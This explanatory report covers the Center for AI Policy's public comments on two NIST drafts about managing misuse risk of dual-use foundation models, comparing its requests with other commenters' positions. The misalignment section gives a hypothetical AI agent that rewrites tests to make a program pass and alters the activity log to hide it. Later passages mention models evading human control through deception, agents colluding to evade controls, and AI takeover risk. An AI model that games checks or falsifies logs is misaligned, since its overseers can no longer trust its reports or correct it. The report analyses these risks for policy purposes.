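# The Center for AI Policy's comments on NIST AI 800-1, the draft US guidance on misuse of AI models

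## The draft guidance and the two comments

NIST AI 800-1 is a draft set of voluntary guidelines from the US government. It advises developers of powerful AI models on how to keep other people from deliberately using those models to cause harm. The US AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, both titled "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models", and asked the public to comment on each. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington that wanted Congress to pass binding AI safety laws, commented on both.

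### Origin

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the agency within the US Department of Commerce that writes technical standards and guidelines. It is not a regulator, and a company that ignores its guidance breaks no law. The AI Safety Institute, an office inside NIST, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Mondaq's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, it still works with companies through voluntary guidelines and best practices.

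President Biden ordered the guidance in Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1(a)(ii) told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to help AI developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", run red-teaming tests, in which a team deliberately attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Clause (A) of that section called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of such models. Most of NIST AI 800-1 addresses clause (A), since only one of the 21 practices in the first draft is specifically about red-teaming.

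The Department of Commerce released the first draft as one of five products on July 26, 2024, the deadline, 270 days after the order. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024) notes that the White House emphasized meeting the deadline. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), published on August 8, set September 9 as the last day for comments and listed five optional questions. These covered what would make the objectives hard to meet in practice, and how misuse risks vary with how a developer releases a model and what kind of material it handles. They also covered real-world monitoring, documentation that is useful without exposing confidential information, and cooperation between companies along the supply chain.

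The second draft also cites as authority a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, dated October 24, 2024. The memorandum directed the Institute itself to issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model, and as misuse

A foundation model is a large AI model that people can use for many purposes, such as the language models behind chatbots. Both drafts take their definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) defines it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human-supplied labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform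 very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically against many targets; and evading human control through deception.

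The guidance still covers a model with safeguards, because the test is what the model is capable of. It excludes smaller specialist models, although NIST acknowledges in a note that people can misuse some of these too, including image generators. This leaves a gap in one of the guidance's own examples, because models well below the size limit can produce abusive images.

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The first draft's examples are the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; deception and obfuscation; and the generation of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), drops deception and obfuscation from these examples. It also states explicitly that risk combines the probability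 of a harm with its size.

The first draft covers only intentional misuse. It excludes bias, discrimination, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and accidental harms to public safety. In NIST's view, misuse risk depends partly on the model, but also on what malicious actors want and can afford, and on how well society defends itself. Controls on dangerous physical materials, for instance, may affect the real risk of an attack more than the model does.

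### How the guidance is built

Both drafts have seven objectives. In the first draft they ask a developer, in plain words, to:

1. work out in advance how people might misuse the model;
2. decide how much misuse risk is acceptable, and plan to stay within it;
3. keep others from stealing the model;
4. measure the risk, by testing what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold;
5. release the model, or widen access to it, only once the risk is under control;
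6. watch for misuse after release and respond to it;
7. tell the public and other interested parties how it manages the risk.

The second draft keeps the seven objectives but rewords them. For example, the objective on theft became "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". The "if necessary" suits developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

For each objective, the draft lists practices, which are suggested ways of achieving it. Each practice comes with recommendations, which are points that often determine whether the practice works. Each also comes with documentation that the developer could share with the public or selected parties as evidence of whether and how it carried out the practice. If a developer uses another approach, NIST suggests providing a similar level of documentation and explaining why the alternative should work at least as well.

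Practice 1.1 of the first draft is to identify and maintain a list of threat profiles. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, for what task, and how that would cause harm. The practice belongs to the first objective, under which a developer assesses what malicious actors could do with a model, starting before the model exists.

For each profile on the list, NIST recommends that the developer specify the capabilities of concern, the people who might exploit them, and the malicious tasks those people might accomplish. The developer should consider known misuse risks, such as weapons development, automated cyberattacks and abusive imagery. It should also consider consulting outside experts who can spot gaps, possibly giving them access to the model for open-ended experiments. As documentation, NIST proposes the list itself, an account of how the developer chose the profiles and judged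 their coverage adequate, and a description of the experts involved and what they did.

A note in the second draft gives the example of a model that can discover software vulnerabilities automatically. NIST treats a criminal organization and a nation state as distinct threat profiles because they might use the same ability in different ways.

Much of the later work depends on this list. Under Practice 1.2, the developer estimates for each profile how much damage successful misuse would do and how much the model would help compared with the tools the actor already has. Under Practice 2.1, it sets a risk threshold for each profile, which is a level of risk it declares unacceptable. Under Practice 4.1, it records which tests it ran for each. A danger missing from the list could therefore go unexamined in all of these steps, which is a good reason to involve outsiders early. But the first draft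 only recommends that developers "consider" this, and the second no longer includes the experts' role in the documentation for this practice. The second draft does recommend more detailed profiles, which should set out the whole chain of tasks that leads to harm and where in the chain the model would help.

NIST acknowledges that the methods are immature, and each draft lists seven difficulties. Success on one test task may be poor evidence of performance on another that looks closely related. Evaluators cannot safely or ethically imitate everything a malicious actor would do, and the expertise needed to judge a biological or chemical threat is scarce and often closely guarded. The second draft is blunter than the first about safeguards, calling them "often underdeveloped and brittle." A model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply when someone rephrases them.

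### What changed in the second draft

The Institute released the second draft on January 15, 2025, and took comments until March 15. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society commented in the first round, and lists five main changes.

Three appendices are new. One describes existing approaches to measuring misuse risk, and the other two apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. The chemical and biological appendix is 16 pages, nearly as long as the main text.

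NIST also put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what malicious actors could already do without it. The first draft included this comparison in Practice 1.2, but the second makes it part of the whole document's scope. This could make the guidance much less demanding, because developers compare their models with existing tools, including other AI models. As capable models spread, each new one adds less to what is already available, even if the total danger has grown.

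NIST says it also updated the guidelines so that developers of open models can apply them in proportion. These developers let anyone download the weights (the parameters of the finished model). The last change NIST lists concerns the supply chain, which it had asked commenters about in August. A new section describes what eight groups other than the original developer can do. For example, cloud companies can protect model weights, app stores can set terms of service that discourage misuse, and members of the public can report incidents.

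NIST's list omits a smaller edit, which changed "guidelines" in the first draft's opening sentence to "voluntary guidelines" in the second's. The list also does not link any change to a particular commenter, so readers cannot tell from it whether CAIP or anyone else prompted one.

### CAIP and its comments

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers and never had more than ten full-time employees. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its mission as urging Congress to pass laws that would make developers less likely to build or deploy extremely dangerous AI models. Commenting to agencies was a small part of its work. Green-Lowe counted 13 administrative filings and 406 congressional meetings. The group was funded mainly by individual donors and, by its own account, took no money from companies that design or build AI. Donations ran short, and CAIP's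 donation page states that it ceased most active operations as of June 2025 and had laid off most of its staff, with a small reserve left for reviewing federal legislation and supporting a grassroots network. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee's account, says that CAIP "is no more" and attributes this to both the group's own hiring mistakes and funders' preference for research over advocacy.

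CAIP posted a summary of its first comment on its website on September 16, 2024, a week after the deadline, and a summary of its second on March 19, 2025, four days after the second deadline. It may have submitted the comments themselves earlier. This report's account of CAIP's requests is based on the two summaries.

In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the group praised the first draft for its risk thresholds, its "whistleblowing requirements" (in fact suggestions, like everything else in the document) and its safe harbors, which are promises by a developer not to sue or ban outside researchers who test its models in good faith. It sorted its feedback into three categories:

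- the design of the process as a whole, including who the documentation is for and when each practice should take place;
- refinements to individual practices, so that they serve their objectives better;
- minor corrections of grammar and wording.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) is more specific. CAIP welcomed several revisions that it saw as in line with its earlier feedback, and then numbered five changes that it still wanted:

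1. Companies should determine which levels of risk are unacceptable before they measure the risk.
2. NIST should clarify which documentation developers ought to share beyond their public transparency reports.
3. Companies should commit themselves not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.
4. Incident reports should cover security incidents as well as confirmed misuse.
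5. A new appendix should give examples of deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness.

Both comments also accept that the guidance covers only misuse, but ask NIST to address misalignment risk too. This is the risk that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users with no malicious person involved.

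## Requests on timing, documentation and scope

In both comments, CAIP urged NIST to specify when a developer should carry out each practice and who should receive the documentation, and to publish guidance on misalignment as well. The second draft made some progress on the first request, a little on the second and none on the third.

### When each practice applies

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to add a "roadmap addendum" to the guidance, specifying when developers should carry out the practices. NIST's first draft already used "roadmap" in Practice 2.2, but for a plan that each developer would write for its own models.

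In the first draft, NIST left timing largely to developers, advising them to "assess which practices are most relevant at each point in the lifecycle". It did specify timing for some practices, such as estimating a model's capabilities before building it, and comparing the risk from theft with the developer's own risk tolerance before developing a more capable model. It specified no timing for Practice 4.1, on measuring capabilities.

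For the second draft, NIST added Figure 1, a circular diagram with the seven objectives on the inside and the stages of the AI lifecycle around the outside. NIST adapted the stages from a framework by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to the caption, planning, protecting the model and disclosure may apply at every stage. The figure therefore ties only four objectives to particular stages, namely identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring misuse. CAIP had asked about practices, but the figure doesn't show where the second draft's 20 practices fit in the lifecycle.

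The reworded practices give more detail on timing than the figure does. Under the first objective, NIST now has the developer forecast the model's capabilities, then draw up threat profiles, then assess the risk. In the first draft, the forecast came last. The developer should now have the threat profiles ready before training starts, and should test capabilities during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a larger system. The second draft is less definite about theft than the first, however. NIST removed the separate practice of comparing risk with tolerance before development, and kept only the general advice not to develop a model that depends on secrecy until the risk of unauthorized access is low enough.

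In its 2025 comment, CAIP cited the added detail on timelines as its example of a change in line with its earlier feedback. It also approved of NIST presenting the lifecycle as iterative, with developers returning to the same steps as a model changes. The comment's summary does not repeat the request for a roadmap, although the first of CAIP's five remaining requests, on risk thresholds, is also about the order of work.

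Another commenter disliked the feature that CAIP praised. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the institute, a California think tank, objected that the OECD stages overlap and do not necessarily follow one another. It thought this would make it harder to attach a particular safeguard to the stage where it belongs. The institute proposed seven stages instead:

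- data collection and preprocessing;
- model architecture;
- training and evaluation;
- deployment;
- application;
- user interaction;
- monitoring and maintenance.

Both views are partly right. Developers do repeat tests and revise safeguards, but some steps lose most of their value if done late. For example, a threat profile written after training cannot affect what goes into the training data. Figure 1 does not mark such steps, though a roadmap of the kind CAIP first requested could have.

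It is hard to say how much of the change was due to CAIP. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had asked for a similar but more ambitious change. The first recommendation in its response to the first draft was to restructure all seven objectives and their practices to follow a model's life, from pre-training assessment to post-incident analysis. NIST instead kept the objectives in the same order and added lifecycle material to the existing structure. This is closer in form to CAIP's addendum, but the idea of organizing the guidance by lifecycle is at least as much IAPS's.

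NIST left the figure out of its list of key updates and credited no individual commenter. Other groups also saw their influence in the new text. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The evidence shows only that CAIP was one of at least two groups that asked for clearer timing, and that NIST then provided some.

### Who should receive the documentation

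In 2024 CAIP asked NIST to clarify who the documentation listed under the practices is meant for, which includes threat profiles, test results and summaries of security measures. The first draft did not say which documents were suitable for the public and which were suitable only for "select parties".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, made the same request in more detail. MIRI (2024) wanted NIST to recommend who should receive each document, with publication as the default. Before publishing, a developer would assess whether the information could be dangerous, for example by drawing attention to a new kind of misuse. If so, the developer would share the document only with a limited group, such as regulators, auditors, security experts and possibly other AI developers.

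Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would have given companies more choice over what to disclose. They suggested that each developer set out in a policy what it will share, with whom, and what it will withhold. Such a policy would at least let outsiders see what a company had decided to withhold, but two companies could make quite different decisions. They also wanted companies to report certain information directly to the government.

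The first draft came closest to naming an audience in Practice 7.2, on disclosing risk management practices. NIST rewrote that practice for the second draft, and the new version serves a different purpose.

| Practice 7.2 | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To promote accountability | To advance the science of AI safety |
| Recipients | Parties effectively independent of the model's development and deployment | Other developers, downstream deployers and others in the AI supply chain, "as appropriate" |
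| Recipients' role | To hold the developer to account, for instance by disclosing its failings publicly | Not specified |
| Level of detail | At least as much as the documentation lists for each practice | The same |
| Threat profiles | No separate advice | Share with the supply chain and the public, except where the details are too sensitive |

The second version identifies the readers of a developer's documents more clearly, which is part of what CAIP wanted, but they are different readers from those in the first version. A company that builds products on someone else's model may depend on the developer for access and has its own reasons to protect the model's reputation. NIST does count outside auditors as part of the supply chain, so a developer could still send them its documents, and elsewhere in the second draft NIST credits auditors with helping to keep developers accountable. But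 nothing in the practice now recommends that any recipient be independent or free to publish what it finds.

A smaller addition has a similar effect. Under Practice 6.3, on reporting channels, the second draft adds a document that summarizes possible weaknesses in the developer's tests and safeguards, possible deficiencies in its risk management, and errors in its earlier disclosures. NIST marks this document "for internal use", one of the few places where it states an audience. This keeps inside the company much of what the independent recipients in the first draft would have needed to know. CAIP did not object to either change in its published summary.

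The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, worried in its comments on the first draft that developers would disclose too much. SIIA (2024) argued that publishing key details about misuse risks, and about how a developer manages them, could give attackers a "roadmap for malicious behavior". It added that companies might hesitate to release models if disclosure exposed them to legal liability. Abbate and Lekas, who signed the letter for SIIA, repeated the point about attackers in an article, using detailed information on safeguards as their example.

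NIST had anticipated some of this. In Practice 7.1 of the first draft, on public transparency reports, it told developers to publish test methods and results without details that would endanger public safety, and to describe safeguards without details that would make them ineffective. SIIA quoted both limits but still called the practice overly broad. SIIA had a point, because a developer may not know in advance which details will help an attacker.

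NIST added further protection in the second draft. If details are sensitive, a developer may limit what it shares, or tell only the appropriate national security authorities. A good example of SIIA's concern is the first draft's summary of the strategies a red team used to try to get past a model's safeguards. NIST also replaced that item with a "high-level summary" of the results.

CAIP's question matters for that same item because an account of successful attacks would be dangerous on a public website but very useful to an auditor judging whether the developer has fixed the problem. SIIA's security argument is strong against publication but much weaker against confidential review. If NIST had stated an audience for each document, it could have kept the summary of strategies and restricted who saw it. That would not have resolved the argument about liability, because a company worried about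 lawsuits would want to avoid an independent reviewer with the power to publish its failings.

NIST did sort information by audience in its appendix on chemical and biological risks. One list covers material that may be useful to publish, including the general framework for building threat scenarios, broad categories of threat actors and how a developer chose its expert panel. A second list covers material that may be suitable only for a limited group: detailed scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm, and information about particular pathogens. NIST still recommends deciding case by case, but developers can use the lists as a starting point.

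The main text has no equivalent, and in March 2025 CAIP asked again. This request was narrower. It took the public transparency reports as given and asked only about the documentation beyond them. Practice 7.2 tells developers to share at least as much detail as the documentation lists contain, but the words "as appropriate" and the document reserved for internal use weaken that instruction. A developer could withhold a great deal and still claim to have followed the practice.

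### Misalignment

In both 2024 and 2025, CAIP accepted that the guidance would cover only misuse, but its request on misalignment changed. In 2024 it called misalignment an "equally important and parallel" concern and encouraged NIST either to write similar guidelines for it or to expand the existing ones. In 2025 it no longer suggested expanding the guidelines and asked for a complementary document on "technical risks", such as misalignment and loss of control.

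Suppose a software company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to make a program pass its tests. The agent rewrites the tests because that is easier than repairing the program, and it alters the activity log to hide the change, though nobody involved meant any harm.

NIST's practices would do little about this, because they start from a threat profile, which requires a malicious actor. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help, because the request was harmless. Monitoring for misuse targets suspicious users, but here the user is the victim. Capability tests might show that the agent can falsify a log, but not whether it tends to do so unasked. Some of the guidance would still be useful, such as releasing a model in stages, but a developer could follow all the guidance and never look for the problem.

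NIST's second draft explicitly excludes accidental harms, which the first also excluded. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, welcomed the second draft's clearer statement of its limits.

The limits fit awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, however. One of the executive order's three examples of a dangerous ability is evading human control through deception. A person could exploit that ability, but a misaligned model would also need it to escape correction. A model can therefore fall under the guidance because it could evade human control, yet the guidance deals only with people who might misuse it. The second draft has an appendix for each of the order's other two examples, weapons and cyberattacks, but none for evading control.

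Like CAIP, MIRI acknowledged that the guidance was limited to misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It had already raised misalignment with NIST in June 2024, before the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 came out. In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), on a separate NIST document about generative AI, MIRI asked for a dedicated category of misalignment risks, which it defined as risks that arise when a system's objectives, actions or behaviors do not align with human values, intentions or expectations.

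MIRI's September letter added two points that are missing from CAIP's summaries. The first is that misuse can make accidents more likely, because a malicious user may run a powerful model without proper precautions or use it to speed up unsafe AI development. The second is that developers might use weak arguments to show that they were within their own limits on misuse. MIRI feared that such arguments would then become standard practice for misalignment, where they are even less valid. This is a good reason to prefer CAIP's later request for a separate document to its earlier suggestion that NIST might expand the misuse guidelines.

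The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a first step that would fit within the existing text. Both drafts advise developers to consider insider threats, by which NIST means people who work on the model and act maliciously or help an outside attacker. The institute recommended that NIST treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, since an agent with legitimate access might drift from its intended task or collude with other agents to evade controls. The guidance would then cover the log-altering agent, and developers could respond with familiar security measures such as restricted access. The institute conceded that research on the subject was still underdeveloped, and that is also the best argument for NIST's decision to begin with misuse.

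The second draft contained no misalignment guidance, and the next document in the series, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST took comments on a draft of it until March 31, 2026. NIST came closer to CAIP's concern when it asked for public input on the security of AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the filings and found that the most common requests included giving agents only the access they need, monitoring them as they run with a way to undo their actions, and matching human oversight to the level of risk. Such controls restrict an agent whether the danger comes from an attacker or from the model itself.

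## Requests on risk thresholds, staff reports, security incidents and deployment

In March 2025, the Center for AI Policy asked for clearer advice on sharing documentation and for changes to the guidance on risk thresholds, staff reports, security incidents and deployment. The request about thresholds matters most because NIST had removed the practice that recommended them.

### Risk thresholds

In Practice 2.1 of the first draft, NIST asked developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile. A developer might have one threshold for an amateur trying to make a toxin and another for a criminal group automating cyberattacks. To set each threshold, the developer would consider how much the model cut the cost of the malicious task, how many more people could accomplish it, and how much larger or better the attack could be. It would also weigh the model's benefits.

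Later practices relied on these thresholds. NIST advised developers to adjust or halt development until the risk from theft was within the thresholds, and to record at each release why they believed the model's risks were also within them. It also suggested leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the most risk the developer would tolerate.

For the second draft, NIST replaced Practice 2.1 with an exercise in which the developer forecasts the model's capabilities and matches each worrying one with measures to reduce the risk, such as filtering the training data or restricting who may use the model. The developer also documents how it chose the measures and why it thinks they are adequate. NIST still tells developers to consider their "organizational risk tolerances" and to record at release that the risks are within them. But no practice recommends where to set a tolerance,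 and neither draft's glossary defines the term.

NIST also changed the margin of safety, which now lies between the estimated risk and the risk the developer anticipates in the real world. A developer can therefore leave a margin without ever stating a limit. NIST had advised developers to decide whether a risky deployment should be "modified, delayed, or canceled", but it now mentions only modifying or delaying it.

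In 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what levels of risk are unacceptable before they measure the risk. This request went beyond restoring the first draft's risk thresholds, which CAIP had named among that draft's strengths. The first draft listed the objective on thresholds before the one on measurement, but it also advised developers to refine thresholds "continuously", for example when the expected benefits increased. A developer could follow that advice and still raise a threshold after a bad test result.

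An invented example shows the difference this would make. A developer wants to know how much its new model helps a novice attacker. It recruits 200 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Ten of the 100 people in the first group succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 in the second, so the model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points.

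If the developer set a limit of 10 points beforehand, the model exceeds it. The developer should then follow its own rule and add safeguards and test again, restrict the release, or postpone it. Its managers can still release the model unchanged, but they would have to override a limit in the company's records.

Now suppose the developer has already announced a release date and sets no limit until it sees the result. It could then choose a limit of 20 points, or argue that three quarters of the novices still failed or that the task was easier than a real attack. The staff might sincerely believe these arguments, but a developer can nearly always find a reason to release the model, so a limit chosen after the test would rarely stop a release.

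The developer would also need to choose the comparison in advance. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit, endorsed measuring marginal risk and gave the example of comparing an AI system with online search. If the hypothetical developer instead compared its model with an older AI model, and 22 of 100 novices succeeded with the older one, the increase would be 3 points rather than 15 and the model would pass.

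The main argument against advance limits is that nobody can yet measure misuse risk well enough to apply them. In the example, with 100 people in each group, chance alone gives the increase a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points, so the true figure could easily be above or below the limit.

To turn a higher success rate on a test into an estimate of risk, the developer would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them could obtain the materials, and how much harm a successful attack would do. If its estimates of the number of attempts ranged from 1 to 50 a year, its estimates of the risk would vary fifty-fold.

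Schuett and colleagues objected to the first draft because they considered risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a developer should release a model. They recommended adding capability thresholds. A risk threshold is based on the probability and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold is based on what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate. Developers can check capabilities more reliably, but risk is what ultimately matters, so Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would then release a model only if it lacked the dangerous capabilities or had adequate safeguards. They said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already worked this way.

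The 10-point limit in the example is closer to a capability threshold, since it applies to a test result. Schuett and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't undermine CAIP's point about timing. They also wanted developers to compare test results with thresholds set beforehand.

NIST's new Practice 2.1 resembles half of the Center for AI Policy's proposal, in that it links capabilities to safeguards. But it doesn't ask developers to specify the test result at which a safeguard becomes necessary. A developer could write that a model with significant biological capabilities needs restricted access, and decide later whether 25 out of 100 novices succeeding in a test counts as significant.

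RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds. Three other groups stressed that the methods were immature but drew different conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum called the science of measuring AI safety "relatively immature" and wanted best practices to change as knowledge improved, but took no position on thresholds. The AI Alliance argued that NIST should recommend research into safety protocols instead of expecting developers to use protocols that did not yet exist. SIIA suggested labeling practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking, which would have let NIST keep thresholds in the document while admitting that developers could not yet apply them precisely.

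Poor measurement is a weak reason to choose a limit after seeing the result. The less conclusive a test is, the more the decision depends on judgment, which commercial pressure can influence. A better objection to setting the limit beforehand is that the developer might put it in the wrong place, because it doesn't yet know what the test can detect. A limit that is too low will hold back harmless models, while one that is too high will give false reassurance.

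A developer could deal with this by setting its limit before each round of tests and recording its reasons for any change. This would also suit the repeated testing in the second draft, where the developer always has results from earlier rounds. The developer should also decide beforehand how to treat uncertainty. For example, if it required the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below 10 points, passing would be harder with a small study, which would give the developer a reason to run a larger one.

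### Protection for staff who report problems

In Practice 6.3 of both drafts, NIST recommends policies that "protect and reward" people who report model issues related to misuse risk, and a formal process for dealing with concerns promptly. The process was for employees and contractors in the first draft, but NIST opened it to the public in the second. NIST also changed the practice's heading from protections for internal reporting to "misuse reporting mechanisms". CAIP wanted NIST to encourage a more definite protection, a commitment by companies not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.

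A commitment not to retaliate would define what protection means, which NIST leaves open. Without one, a company could keep an employee's name confidential, regard that as protection, and later pass them over for promotion because of the report. The commitment would prohibit this and give the employee something specific to cite in a dispute.

CAIP's proposal would also cover more reports. Suppose an engineer warns that colleagues tested the safeguards on an outdated version of a model, but is mistaken. The company might conclude that its policy did not apply because there was no issue with the model. CAIP's condition of good faith would protect an honest mistake like this. Its phrase "safety concerns" is also broad enough to include a warning that a model is deceiving its developers, even if no malicious user is involved.

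NIST already recommends a similar promise to outside researchers, the safe harbor in Practice 6.4. There seems to be little reason to give employees a vaguer one. Employees often know more about a company's shortcuts than outside researchers, and they have more to lose because the company controls their pay and careers.

The company making the promise would usually decide whether a report was in good faith and whether a later dismissal was related to it. CAIP's published request does not mention an independent person to hear such disputes. It also refers only to employees, while NIST's process for handling concerns includes contractors, who may be easier to dismiss without explanation.

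### Security incidents

In Practice 7.3 of the second draft, NIST advises the developer to define which kinds of misuse to report, collect verified cases in a standard format, and share them with others, such as incident databases and other model developers. The first draft's version had a broader heading, "incidents and hazards", but its recommendations also dealt only with misuse. CAIP asked NIST to include security incidents.

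NIST distinguishes unauthorized access, which generally means breaking into a system, from unauthorized use, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. If an intruder copied a model's weights from a company's servers, that would be unauthorized access. But if nobody had yet seen the copy in use, there would be no verified misuse, and the developer would have nothing to report under Practice 7.3. NIST does advise developers to adjust or halt development when they learn of an increased risk of unauthorized access, but that advice doesn't include warning anyone else.

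Yet a warning would be most useful after a model is stolen and before any misuse is confirmed. The thief can run the model on private computers, where the developer cannot monitor it or shut it down, and can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. A warning would let other companies check their systems for the same kind of intrusion and let government agencies prepare for the attacks that the model makes easier. If the developer waited for confirmed misuse, the warning might come after the damage, or never, since the developer might not find out what the thief had done.

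Schuett and colleagues had already proposed that developers distinguish safety incidents from security incidents in their reports, because these usually carry different risks and need different responses. They also proposed that developers consider reporting near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not. NIST included neither proposal in Practice 7.3.

CAIP's one-line request leaves open what counts as a security incident, which could be anything from a lost laptop to a stolen model. Reports of every failed break-in would make the serious cases hard to find. A detailed report of a weakness the company has not yet fixed could also help attackers.

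NIST could have dealt with both. Its glossary defines unauthorized access partly as obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model or any of its capabilities that may introduce misuse risk. Developers who reported only incidents that met this definition would leave out most minor breaches. Under Practice 7.3, developers should also consider the risks of disclosure, so a company could inform the authorities and other developers first, and publish the details after fixing the weakness.

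### Deployment options

In its last numbered request, CAIP asked for an appendix with examples of deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness. NIST had addressed the subject in both drafts, but mostly in general terms.

In Practice 5.1 of the first draft, NIST asked developers to consider what access a malicious actor could get from each planned release. It gave three examples. A developer can offer a model through an API, a connection that lets users send requests to a model on someone else's computers. It can also let users fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further on their own data. Or it can publish the weights. The more access users have, the less control the developer keeps:

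| Level of access | What users can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send requests and receive answers | It can monitor use, block harmful requests and withdraw the model |
| API with fine-tuning | Also change the model's behavior by training it further | It can still monitor use and withdraw the model, but has fewer ways to stop users from defeating the safeguards |
| Published weights | Run, modify and share their own copies | It has very little control over copies that people have already downloaded |

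The equivalent practice in the second draft, 5.2, no longer includes these examples. NIST asks only whether a planned release could affect how many people have access to the model, or how much access they have. The most specific advice is now in Appendix B, under "Release the model in stages", where NIST suggests offering a model through an API to understand its effects before publishing the weights. It also suggests starting with a limited audience, for example by working with cybersecurity professionals to fix bugs before making the model widely available. The suggestion to try an API first is new, but the first draft's appendix already included gradual access and a warning that developers can do little to recall published weights.

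This gave CAIP some of what it wanted, but NIST does not show which release strategy suits which risk. A worked example could use a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. The developer might first give it to the maintainers of widely used software, then open a monitored API once those maintainers had fixed the worst flaws. The example would also have to state what evidence, if any, would justify publishing the weights.

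Developers of open models might be wary of such an appendix. The AI Alliance, commenting on the first draft six months before CAIP's request, objected to recommendations that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use or moderate its behavior after release. It thought these were incompatible with open models, which get much of their value from having no central control. It also pointed out that theft is little or no threat to a model that anyone can download. The Alliance instead suggested testing and fine-tuning a model before release, giving safety tools to the companies that adapt it, collecting reports of harmful outputs, and paying bounties for vulnerabilities.

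The first draft was more flexible than this criticism implies. NIST already acknowledged there that developers who publish weights may need other ways to detect misuse and may not be able to reduce access afterwards. In the second draft, it added advice similar to the Alliance's, recommending that these developers maintain a way to find out about misuse and work with the platforms that host their models.

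Staged release could still be a problem for open developers, since a small research group may not have the money to run an API before it publishes a model's weights. CAIP's appendix would be more useful to such a group if it included examples for open release, with more of the work done before publication. Such examples would also fit SIIA's recommendation that NIST tailor its guidance to a model's degree of openness.

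Examples would not settle when a model is too dangerous to publish. Schuett and colleagues recognized that open models help research, allow outside scrutiny and spread control more widely, but still recommended that developers not publish the weights of a model more capable than all existing models. The Alliance proposed no comparable limit. The argument for fixing limits in advance is especially strong for open models, because a company that discovers a danger after publishing the weights cannot withdraw them as it could withdraw a model behind an API.

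## Whether the guidance should be binding

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) campaigned for binding law, but in its two published summaries it did not ask NIST to make the guidance binding. In 2025 it wanted NIST to "recommend" that companies decide in advance what levels of risk are unacceptable, and to "encourage" them to commit to non-retaliation policies. Even if NIST had agreed to everything, companies could still have declined to follow the guidance.

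In 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) used loose language about whether the guidance was binding. It correctly introduced the practices as voluntary, but then said it had replied to NIST "to help shape these rules effectively", wrote of "whistleblowing requirements", and called AI safety "a pressing regulatory challenge". These phrases fit the law CAIP wanted better than they fit the draft guidance. NIST had no power to make the practices compulsory, so CAIP took that demand to Congress and the White House.

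### CAIP's case for law

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) argued most directly for binding rules in a 2024 article about a group of NIST documents on generative AI. It wrote that "relying on voluntary standards is not enough", because many companies would "recklessly choose to ignore them" however complete the standards were. It wanted Congress to require developers to meet minimum safety standards.

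The article mainly criticized NIST AI 600-1, a profile of the risks of generative AI. The profile listed twelve categories of risk but omitted what CAIP called takeover risk, the risk that AI systems permanently escape human control. CAIP argued that AI agents would have large advantages over people even if they were no more intelligent, since they can copy themselves in minutes and run on a few cents' worth of electricity. It thought the stakes were too high to let companies decide for themselves whether to make their products safe.

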